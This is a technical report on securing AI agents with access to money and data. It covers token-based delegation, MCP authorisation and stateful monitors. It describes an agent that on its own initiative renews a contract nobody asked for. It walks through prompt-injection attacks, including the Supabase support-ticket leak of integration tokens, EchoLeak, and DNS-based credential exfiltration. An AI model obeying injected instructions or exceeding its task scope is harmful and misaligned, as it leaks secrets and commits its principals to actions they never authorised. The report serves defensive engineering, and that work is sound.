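# Authentication and runtime controls for AI agents that handle money and personal data

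## How AI agents get access to other systems

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and, with little supervision, chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal. A model without tools can only produce text. If a user asks it to arrange a meeting, it can list the steps, but the user still has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user as the model's hands. With tools, the model can do these things itself, but only if it has access to the calendar, the files and the mailbox. The operators of those systems then need a way to identify the agent and whom it is acting for, and to decide whether to allow the action.

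Computer security has dealt with questions about access for decades. Agents make them harder because an agent chooses its own steps, and the text it reads along the way can change those choices.

Suppose a company sets up an agent to pay its supplier invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up each invoice in the accounting system and pays it from the company's bank account. A few years ago most companies would have refused to allow this, but attitudes are changing quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that this level of access is now routine. The company says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access. It deploys them anyway because it would now give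 up a lot by not using them.

### The loop of model, harness and tool calls

The model has no direct access to the bank or the mailbox. It reaches them through ordinary software called the harness, which supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The definition in United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also includes tracking a task's state so that the agent can resume work later. A tool call is a request by the agent to another program, such as to read a record, send an email or make a payment. The request is a short structured message containing the tool's name and the details it needs, which for a payment might be the payee, the amount and the account number.

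*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens in response. If these request a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

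On the first pass, the invoice agent might fetch new emails, and the loop adds their text to the prompt. On the second, the agent might look up an invoice number from one of those emails in the accounting system, and the loop adds that record too. On the third, it might make a payment using an account number that the model copied from the prompt. That number could have come from the accounting record or the email, and the basic loop doesn't check which.

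The harness is an obvious place for such a check, but a harness does not necessarily include one. In Codex, for example, a sandbox limits which files and network connections the built-in command tool can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other providers, which have to enforce their own limits.

Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes MCP as an open standard for how models communicate with outside data sources and tools. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

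### Instructions and data in one stream of text

By the time the invoice agent is ready to pay, its prompt contains the company's instructions, an employee's request, a supplier's email and an accounting record. The harness labels each piece with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. The model still receives all the text and its labels as a single sequence of tokens.

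The supplier's email is untrusted input, meaning content that an outsider can write or alter and that the agent will read. The email might include an instruction to send the payment to a different account. If the model follows that instruction as if it came from its user, the email has worked as a prompt injection.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against taking the comparison too far. Programmers can send a database the command and the data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C therefore thinks there may never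 be a complete fix. Developers can put markers around an email or add a written warning about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these as useful practices that create no hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that role labels fail because the model goes by how text sounds. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the labels. They then tried it on a conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning" with the correct label, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled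 as coming from the user. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles, and 70% where it measured the most.

There is a theoretical argument as well. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a detector that looks at the model's internal representation of some text and has to judge whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

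½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the trusted and untrusted representations lie. It equals 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. At the model's input, a word gets the same representation whoever wrote it, so the two overlap and the error cannot be zero. Deeper in the model, each representation also reflects the surrounding text. There, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap instead of deriving it, so this part of the argument is only as good as the assumption. They go on to prove that no defence working purely inside such a shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention. The theorem does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

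Prompt injection attacks often fail in tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5, a model from mid-2026. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. But anyone can email a company's invoice address as often as they like, and one success is enough to move money. Developers also can't count on training with more examples of attacks to prevent this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which such training left agents easier to hijack.

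### Proving identity and granting permission

In access control, a principal is a person, organisation or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that principal may perform the requested action. When the invoice agent sends the bank a payment request, the bank must first check that the request comes from this company's agent, then decide whether the agent may make a payment of this size.

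An agent compromised by a prompt injection can pass both checks, because it is the genuine agent and has permission to pay suppliers. For this reason, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent could do there.

The credential is often an access token, which a program presents to show what it may do. Tokens are usually short-lived and can grant much narrower access than a password. The company could issue one that only lets the agent read invoices for ten minutes, so a thief would gain little from stealing it. OpenAI recommends tokens of this kind and advises companies to keep credentials out of the text that the model processes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute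 of Standards and Technology, identifies OAuth, a standard that covers both tokens and delegation, as MCP's main method for authorising agents.

The usual advice is to limit a token by the principle of least privilege, which means giving each principal only the access its work requires. The invoice agent needs to see invoices but not payroll, and it probably doesn't need to add new suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from four other countries, gives examples of excessive access, including a calendar bot with access to everybody's meetings. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to fixed software. An administrator can work out in advance what a fixed program will need, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Booth and colleagues list how to apply the principle to agents among the questions on which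 they want outside advice.

It also matters whether a program is acting for itself or for a user. A program that backs up the accounts every night acts for itself, with permissions granted by an administrator. If an employee asks the invoice agent to pay a particular bill, the agent is acting for her, and her permissions should limit what it can do. OpenAI advises identifying the person and the running agent separately, and tying each task to both. If the agent used the employee's login, the bank's records would show her making payments that she may never have seen. If it used only its own account, anyone who can get a request to the agent could benefit from all of its access.

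### The confused deputy

Programmers met this second problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was wiped out.

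The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. A confused deputy is a program that ends up using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", each of which identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would then have saved the debugging information using a capability from the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not have supplied one for that file.

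The invoice agent is also a deputy. It can make payments from the company's account, which a supplier cannot do, and it acts on some text written by the supplier. The Australian guidance describes a similar procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. In its scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because every action takes place under a trusted identity.

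Hardy could repair his compiler because separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging information. But in an agent, the same model processes both the company's instructions and the supplier's email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and suggests focusing on limiting what a confused one can do. He likes a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model has only a party's privileges while processing information from that party. While reading a supplier's email, the invoice agent could then do only what the supplier could. This would stop the fraudulent payment, but it would also prevent the agent from paying genuine invoices straight from its inbox.

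### When a case falls outside the rules

Agents can also exceed their authority without any attacker. OpenAI compares an employee, a conventional program and an agent. All three can process an approved invoice, but they respond differently if the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would delay the invoices. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone more senior. The conventional program stops because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing would help it finish its task and try to pay. The vendor and amount might both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract.

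*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people habitually pause when something feels off, while models tend to decide on their own. Developers have been training models to stop and ask more often. In an example from Anthropic, an agent filing travel expenses learns that a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, and asks whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. Anthropic also found that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Such training presumably helps, but it still relies on the model to notice when it should ask. OpenAI recommends an approval step outside the agent for new commitments like the renewal.

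### Three ingredients

The invoice agent reads untrusted input in suppliers' emails, has access to sensitive data in the accounts, and can act outside the company by making payments and sending replies. It is useful because it can do all three. If it couldn't read the emails, someone would have to type in every invoice, and if it couldn't use the accounts and the bank, someone would have to check and pay each one.

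The same combination gives an outsider's text a route to the company's money and records, and Meta has proposed a rule that limits how much of that combination an agent may have in one session. Reviewing each permission separately can miss the danger. OpenAI points out that an agent with access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside can leak that data, so a series of permitted steps can end in something nobody authorised.

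## A support agent that leaked its own database: permitted steps with a forbidden result

In July 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how a coding agent could copy credentials from a company's database into a support ticket that an outsider could read. The outsider had no special access and did not exploit a bug in the database. The agent had permission for every query it ran.

The company in the demonstration kept its data on Supabase, a database service that many small software teams use. Customers filed support tickets through a web form, and the tickets went into the same database as the company's other data. A developer worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which in this case ran on Anthropic's Claude. The agent reached the database through Supabase's MCP server, a program that offers database functions to agents as tools.

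### Three roles and one leak

Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each role may read or change. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the roles in the demonstration. Customers could create their own tickets and messages and do little else. Support staff could read and reply to tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer's agent used a role called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security by design and can run any query on any table.

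One of the sensitive tables, `integration_tokens`, held secret access tokens. Companies typically use such tokens to connect their software to other services, so someone who steals one may be able to use those services in the company's name.

The attacker posed as a customer and filed a ticket containing instructions for the coding agent. Some time later, the developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets. Willison (2025) describes what the agent could then do:

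| What the agent did | The permission check it passed | What the check did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Read the latest support messages | `service_role` may read any table | One message contained instructions from an outsider |
| Read the `integration_tokens` table | `service_role` may read any table | The developer had only asked for tickets, and the request for tokens came from a customer |
| Added a message containing the tokens to the customer's ticket | `service_role` may write to any table | The text came from a secret table, and the customer could read the ticket |

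The attacker then only had to open the ticket, which row-level security also allowed, because it was the attacker's own.

Like Hardy's compiler, the agent used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it. The company had in effect decided that support staff should not read the tokens. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, points out that the database enforced this restriction against support staff but not against an agent reading the same tickets. The agent's setup included no mention of the restriction. The survey adds that the company could have noticed the attack, because no normal support work involves the token table. But an alert would have had to stop the agent between its second and third queries.

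### Supabase's response

In its September 2025 reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase accepted the main point that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. It added that this applies to any tool that lets a model query data repeatedly, and that no Supabase customer had reported a leak through MCP.

Supabase also disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says remains fully enforced. This disagreement is mostly about wording. The database did apply its rules, but the rules exempt `service_role`, and Supabase acknowledges that the agent in the demonstration had this higher privilege.

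Supabase had already tried to make the model harder to fool. Its engineers wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to identify dangerous text. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live data of real customers) and to use a test or anonymised copy instead, which contains no real secrets to steal. However, a developer who wants to see today's tickets needs the live database, and Supabase concedes that many people who build software alone with AI have no other database.

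Supabase also recommends keeping manual approval switched on, so that Cursor asks the user before each tool call. This might have prevented the leak, since a developer who had asked for tickets might well have wondered why the agent was trying to access the token table. But Supabase warns that people get tired of approving requests, and that part of a request can be hidden off the edge of the screen.

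General Analysis built its own scenario, but researchers at Aim Labs found a similar flaw in a product that companies were already using. EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract private data by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything. In earlier attacks of this type, according to Willison (2025), the assistant put private data into the address of a link, and the attacker's server received it when somebody clicked. Copilot had legitimate access to both the email and the private data, just as the Supabase agent had access to both the tickets and the tokens. But Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January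 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Customers didn't have to do anything, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use. Supabase had no equivalent patch to issue, because the danger came from a role that the developer had given the agent.

### Why checking each action is not enough

An ordinary permission check considers who is asking, what they want to do and what they want to do it to:

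check(principal, action, object) = allow or refuse

The system runs this check separately for each request. The same principal, action and object get the same answer, regardless of what has happened between requests.

Suppose a company wants its agent to send nothing outside the company after it reads a customer record. Let R be reading a customer record and S be sending an email to an outside address. The rule permits R alone, S alone, and S followed by R, but it forbids R followed by S.

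No check of the kind above can enforce exactly this rule. Such a check must allow R, because the agent may read a record first, and S, because the agent may send an email before it has read anything. But then it will also allow S after R, because the principal, action and object are the same as when S comes first. The company could block the forbidden sequence by refusing R or S altogether, but this would also block sequences that the rule permits.

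Adding one bit of memory to the check solves the problem. The check turns on a flag when the agent reads a customer record, and blocks anything the agent tries to send while the flag is on. Its decision then depends on the earlier steps as well as the current one.

A check without memory that inspects each email for customer data would probably catch a token copied character for character. But an agent can also summarise what it has read, translate it or spread it over several messages, and a check that looks at one message at a time has little chance of recognising all of these. The system could instead keep the simple check and remove the agent's permission to send email once it has read a record. This works, but only because the changed permissions store the fact that the agent has read a record, which is a form of memory.

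Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies checks with memory mathematically and proves results about them in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. The model includes a monitor, which corresponds to what this reference calls a reference monitor: a check outside the model through which every consequential action must pass. It has a state and two functions:

decide(state, tool, arguments) = allow or deny, plus a new state

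update(state, event) = a new state

In the simplest version, the state is the set of tools the agent may currently use. The monitor allows a call if its tool is in the set, and it can remove tools from the set when the agent reads untrusted content.

One of Dongol's test cases is an agent that summarises an email and has the user's account number. It has one tool for reading the inbox and another for fetching web pages. The agent is secure with either tool alone, so reviewing the tools separately would miss the leak. When it has both, it can read an email containing an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number, and the attacker learns the number from the request. The monitor can stop the leak by removing the web tool when the agent reads the email.

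Dongol proves a general version of this. If the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, at or before the first untrusted read, then injections cannot add any leaks to those that the agent's task already involves. The proof assumes that a trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted, that each injection triggers a single call, and that the timing of these calls doesn't depend on the secrets. Cursor's agent does not meet the first condition, because its model chooses each call as it goes, so the theorem does not cover the agent as it stood. Dongol remarks that the Supabase leak has the same structure as an attack on a GitHub agent that the paper does model, which is a good reason to expect a similar defence to help.

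The monitor also has to act at the right moment. Dongol compares three agents that read an email and a secret and give up the ability to send messages at different points. If the agent gives it up last, an instruction in the email can make it send out the secret first. If the agent gives it up after reading the email but before reading the secret, it can still leak private data that was in its memory from the start. Only the agent that gives it up before reading the email is safe against every injection of this kind.

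Such rules also block legitimate work. A monitor that removed the Supabase agent's ability to write once it had read a ticket would have prevented the leak, but it would also have stopped the agent from ever answering a ticket. Many agents need to read private data and send some of it to outsiders to do their job. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that tells anyone who asks for a meeting when its user is free.

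To separate intended disclosures from leaks, Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. If an injection makes the assistant send the user's calendar, this doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. Sending a password reset code as well would count, because no email would have made the imaginary agent send one. The comparison is useful, but a monitor that refuses every call would pass it, and it doesn't cover injections that make an agent do damage without revealing anything.

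### Four ways a sequence can go wrong

OpenAI's guide to agent security advises companies to test for failures such as approved capabilities combining to produce an unintended business effect. This can happen in at least four ways. None requires an attacker, although an attacker can make some of them far more likely.

Data that an agent reads in one step can leave in another, as it did in the Supabase demonstration. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that looks even more routine. A maintenance document tells an agent to update a website's DNS record, which is part of the internet's public address book, with a "deployment check" value from a local file. The value is actually the server's credential, and once it is in the record, whoever controls the domain can read it. Zhang and colleagues write that permission to read a value does not establish permission to transmit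 it. Somebody presumably planted that instruction, but a support agent could also leak data by mistake, perhaps by pasting an internal note about one customer into a reply to another.

Small payments can add up to a large loss. If the invoice agent may pay up to €1,000 at a time, twenty payments of €900 would each pass the check, and the company would lose €18,000. A fraudster might split a large sum this way on purpose, but a harness could also cause the loss by accident if it kept retrying a payment that the bank was slow to confirm. Similarly, a support agent may open individual customer records as part of its ordinary work, but opening all of them one by one amounts to copying the database. To prevent this, the check needs to keep a running total, as AGATE does.

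A running total limits how much an agent does, but not what it does. In another of Dongol's test cases, an agent is allowed to send only one message. An injection makes it send a reset code before its genuine reply. The monitor then enforces the limit as intended and blocks the reply, but the reset code has already gone out.

Conditions can also change between the check and the action, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose a manager approves an invoice, and the agent pays it an hour later using the account number in the supplier's record. If a fraudster changes that number during the hour, the money goes to the fraudster. Even without fraud, the supplier gets paid twice if a colleague pays the invoice by hand in the meantime.

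An approval can be misused in the same interval. In Dongol's example, a user approves a reply to an email, and the monitor then lets the agent send one message with any content. An injected instruction makes the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval. Tying the approval to the exact text of the reply prevents this, and tying a payment approval to the exact account number would stop the fraud in the invoice example. Neither would prevent the double payment, where every detail is correct but the company no longer owes the money. To prevent that, the agent, or preferably the payment system, would have to check the accounts again immediately before paying.

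Finally, an allowed action can create a commitment that was never part of the task. In OpenAI's guide, for example, the invoice agent tries to renew the document-signing subscription. OpenAI objects that signing a contract has legal consequences, so a renewal should be outside the agent's task even when the payment is within its limits.

The renewal involves no attacker, and a record of the agent's earlier actions would not help much, because the renewal would be unauthorised even if it were the agent's first action of the day. The check lacks the purpose of the payment. The principal (the invoice agent), the action (a payment) and the object (the vendor) are the same whether the payment settles an old bill or commits the company to another year. A check could distinguish the two if it also had access to the agent's current task and what that task allowed.

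OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task in this way. It suggests that companies work out where an agent also needs outside approval by identifying the most consequential outcome it could produce before anyone else has to make a decision. Payment limits can understate that outcome, because a contract with a small first payment can still be expensive.

### Would narrower permissions have been enough?

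The Supabase leak happened largely because the agent had too much access. It was listing support tickets with a role that could read and change everything in the database. To prevent this leak, the company mostly needed the principle of least privilege rather than a check with memory, but each of the narrower permissions it could have used would have left some risk.

Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode restricted to a single project. The project restriction would have made no difference, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. Read-only mode would have blocked the last step by preventing the agent from adding a message to the ticket.

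Read-only mode would not have stopped the agent from reading the tokens. Once they were in the model's context, the agent might have sent them out through any other tool with outside access. Coding agents often have such tools, for example to run commands or open web pages. *Systematization of Knowledge* is therefore too optimistic when it says that the worst a read-only agent could have done is read some data, which is true only if the agent has no other way to send data out. EchoLeak shows that an attacker doesn't need an agent that can write to a database. Willison thinks the risk remains enormous in read-only mode, and Supabase itself says that prompt injection is still the number one concern in that mode.

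A per-customer credential would have stopped the leak one step earlier. If the agent had held only the permissions of the customer whose ticket it was reading, row-level security would have blocked its request for the token table. David C recommends limiting permissions in this way for language models in general.

But the developer wanted the latest tickets from all customers, so the harness would have had to switch credentials between tickets while the model kept everything it had read. Suppose the agent uses Anna's credential to read her ticket, which includes her home address. It then opens Ben's ticket, finds an instruction to include the previous customer's address in its reply, and does so using Ben's credential. Anna's credential permits reading her ticket and Ben's permits replying to his, so the database would allow both steps.

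The harness could prevent such a leak by clearing the model's context between customers. Two of Dongol's test cases suggest that this works if it is thorough. Both involve an agent that handles emails in a loop and loses its ability to send messages whenever it reads one. The agent leaks data if it regains that ability while an old email is still in its context, but not if it regains it only at the start of a new session with an empty context. Clearing the context may not be enough if the agent has long-term memory, however. In SpAIware, an attack that Dongol also models, an injected instruction got into ChatGPT's long-term memory and from there into later conversations.

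The best option might have been to give the agent the role that the company's support staff already used. The agent could then have listed the tickets and even answered them, but it could not have accessed the token table. A company connecting an agent to its support database should probably start with that role. In this case, the agent could still have done everything the developer asked, although it could not have helped with other parts of the database.

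The support role can read Anna's ticket and write to Ben's, because answering tickets requires both permissions. Those permissions can't be set to block a reply to Ben that contains Anna's address without also blocking a proper reply. To block only the reply that leaks the address, a check would need a record of where the address came from.

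## How an agent proves who it is and for whom it acts: OAuth, the Model Context Protocol and a test of agent frameworks

In the Supabase demonstration, the database's decisions depended on a single role, `service_role`, which did not identify the developer who had asked for the tickets or the task they had set. Existing standards can give a service much more information, including which program is calling, whom it is working for and what that person has allowed.

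Suppose Clara, who works in accounts, asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier's €900 bill. The company pays its bills through an outside payments service, which must decide whether to accept the agent's request.

### Proving which program is calling

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload (a running program) that calls a language model repeatedly until its task ends. The identity therefore belongs to the program, not the model. The draft forbids giving the model any access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could make the model reveal them.

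Many companies already identify workloads with SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. When the invoice agent starts, separate software gathers evidence about it, such as which machine it is running on and which system launched it. If the evidence fits the company's policy, the software issues the agent a certificate and a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs messages with its private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not produce one. The certificate links the public key to the agent's name, and the software automatically replaces the certificate and keys before they expire.

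The agent can then connect using mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one and prove that they hold the matching private key. This works less well if a proxy or load balancer sits between them, because it often ends one encrypted connection and opens another. The payments service would then authenticate the proxy instead of the agent. Kasselman and colleagues suggest signing individual requests in that case, so that the service can still verify the agent's identity. Each signed request should also expire quickly and have a unique number, or someone could copy it and send it again.

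Developers in a hurry often use an API key instead, a fixed string that a program sends with every request. Anyone who finds the string can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the people behind the US standards institute's work on agent identity, warns that companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Workload identity cannot reveal a prompt injection, which changes the text in the model's context and leaves the program as it was.

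### Acting for Clara or acting as itself

The payments service also needs evidence that Clara wants the agent to act for her. Delegation means passing part of one principal's authority to another, in this case from Clara to the agent. In OAuth, an authorisation server handles this by issuing access tokens. The agent sends Clara's browser to that server, where she logs in and sees what access the agent is requesting. If she approves, the server sends the agent a one-time code. The agent returns the code with proof of its own identity and receives an access token.

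Clara's password never reaches the agent. According to NIST, people commonly give agents their own passwords, which is a particular problem in finance, where a company may need to prove who made a transaction.

OAuth has another flow, called client credentials, for an agent that acts on its own behalf. The agent proves its identity and gets a token without a user taking part. This suits a nightly job that matches payments to invoices. It would be a poor choice for Clara's request, though developers may be tempted to use it because they wouldn't have to build a login page. Suppose Clara may approve payments of up to €1,000, while the agent's own account can pay up to €10,000. The service can apply Clara's limit if it receives a delegated token, but with a client-credentials token it can apply only the agent's limit, whoever made the request.

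### Exchanging a broad grant for a narrow token

Clara probably doesn't want to log in for every bill, so she may have given the agent a token with fairly broad access when she first connected it. If the agent sent that token to every service it used, each would receive far more authority than it needed.

Token exchange, defined in the standard RFC 8693, avoids this. The agent sends its current token to the authorisation server and requests another for a particular service and purpose. The server checks the request against its policy and issues the new token, which can also record who delegated to whom. The company still has to configure that policy properly, because the exchange does not by itself guarantee a narrower token.

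OpenAI recommends creating a token for each task. When Clara makes her request, the system creates a task token tied to her and to the running agent. The token can also reflect the task's purpose and scope. The harness exchanges it for a short-lived credential for one service and one action, which lets the company refuse some actions before the agent attempts them. If the agent decided to renew the document-signing subscription from OpenAI's earlier example, a task token for paying one bill would not entitle it to the credential it needed.

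However, someone or something has to turn "please pay the latest bill" into a payee, an amount and a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but their draft does not cover how. This gap is serious because, if the model does the planning after reading the supplier's email, an injected instruction can influence which permissions the agent requests. The authorisation server might then issue a valid token for the wrong payment. The company could reduce this risk by taking the supplier's account number from its own records and having ordinary software fill in the token request.

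### What the payments service checks

An access token is often a short structured document that the authorisation server has signed, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Kasselman and colleagues describe how such a token can identify both the user and the agent. A token for Clara's payment might contain these fields:

| Field | Value in this example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
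| `sub` (the user) | Clara | The service could not apply Clara's limits or record that the agent was acting for her |
| `client_id` (the acting agent) | The invoice agent | The payment would look like Clara's own, and the service could not set a lower limit for the agent than for her |
| `aud` (the audience) | The payments service | Another service that received the token might use it to make payments |
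| `scope` (the type of access) | Create payments | The agent might also be able to add payees or change settings |
| `authorization_details` (the permitted payment) | One payment of €900 to the supplier's account on file | Any payment would pass, to any payee and up to Clara's limit |
| `exp` (the expiry) | Five minutes after issue | A copy in an old log file could still work months later |
| `cnf` (the matching key) | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | Anyone with a copy of the token could use it |

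Many tokens have only a `scope`, which is a broad label. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests added a more detailed field. According to NIST, the extension's designers were responding to concerns that scopes are too coarse.

When the agent presents the token, the payments service should accept it only if all of these hold:

valid signature **and** `aud` = this service **and** time now < `exp` **and** payment within `scope` and `authorization_details` **and** caller holds the key in `cnf`

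The audience check relies on RFC 8707, which lets the agent name the intended service when it requests the token. The service can check the key in two common ways. With DPoP (RFC 9449), the agent uses its private key to sign a small proof for each request. With mutual TLS (RFC 8705), the service compares the fingerprint with the certificate the agent presented. In both cases, someone who steals the token cannot use it without the private key.

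A token without this last check is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. Key-bound tokens are better for payments, but they only protect against theft. An attacker who injects an instruction can misuse the token without stealing it, because the agent already holds the key and its harness will sign any request the model makes.

Even with these fields, a harness that retries a slow payment can use the token twice within the five minutes. To prevent that, the token also needs a unique number, and the payments service has to record which numbers it has already accepted.

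### Narrowing authority at each hop

The invoice agent might pass the supplier's PDF to a sub-agent that extracts the amount and due date. The sub-agent only needs to read one file. If it received a copy of the invoice agent's token and key, an instruction hidden in the PDF could make it send a payment.

To prevent this, each delegation should only ever reduce what the recipient can do. If A₀ is the set of actions Clara allowed, A₁ the set available to the invoice agent and A₂ the set available to the sub-agent, then:

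A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can then do only what is in A₂, however much access the company has given its other agents. Without narrowing, the least secure agent in the chain has as much authority as any other. That could be a problem if the company bought the sub-agent and knows little about how it works.

The same applies inside the payments service, where one request may pass through several smaller programs. Kasselman and colleagues warn against handing the agent's access token from one program to the next. An attacker could find it in a log or crash report and use it to start a new payment for a larger amount. They recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which covers a single transaction and is useless if someone changes its details.

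But narrowing the sub-agent's permissions restricts only what it can do itself. Untrusted text can still pass unchanged from the sub-agent to the agents above it. For example, a sub-agent that can't make payments can return a false account number to the invoice agent, which has permission to pay.

### A draft standard for combining existing parts

Most of the technology used in Clara's payment existed before agents did. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, deliberately propose no new protocol. They argue that people building agents keep reinventing existing security mechanisms, and that the results may not work together.

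Many agents ask the user to confirm an action by clicking a button, as Cursor does before a tool call. Under the draft, such a click does not count as authorisation on its own. The agent must use it to obtain a grant from the authorisation server, which makes the final decision. Otherwise the service would have to rely on the agent's claim that the user clicked. The draft suggests sending the request to the user's phone through an existing OpenID protocol, but says this protocol is poorly suited to confirmations needed halfway through a task.

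Kasselman and colleagues published the third revision in July 2026 as a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, which is not yet a standard and may change considerably.

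### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP already uses many of these mechanisms. An agent's harness contains an MCP client, which connects to servers that offer tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. A client must name the server it will use whenever it requests a token, and a server must reject any token that the authorisation server issued for a different server.

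The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service. An MCP server that calls a bank on Clara's behalf must get a separate token for the bank. The client must create a one-time secret at the start of each login, so that someone who intercepts the code from the authorisation server can't exchange it for a token.

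The July release tightened the rules for clients that use several authorisation servers. An attacker who runs one of these servers could trick a client into sending it a code issued by an honest server. Clients must now check which server a response came from, if the response includes that information, and Model Context Protocol (2026) prohibits reusing a client's credentials with a different authorisation server. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says this makes one organisation less likely to mistakenly accept something issued in another's context.

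The specification leaves a lot to developers, most importantly whether to use authorisation at all. Its authorisation rules apply only to connections over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from the local environment, where a developer may well have put a powerful key that never expires. For web connections, the specification calls for bearer tokens, so a stolen token works until it expires. The specification recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them.

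MCP also does not specify what a scope should mean. A payments server could follow every MCP rule and still define a single scope that allows any payment to any account. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, approved a working-group draft on authorising individual MCP tools, so more detailed rules may follow.

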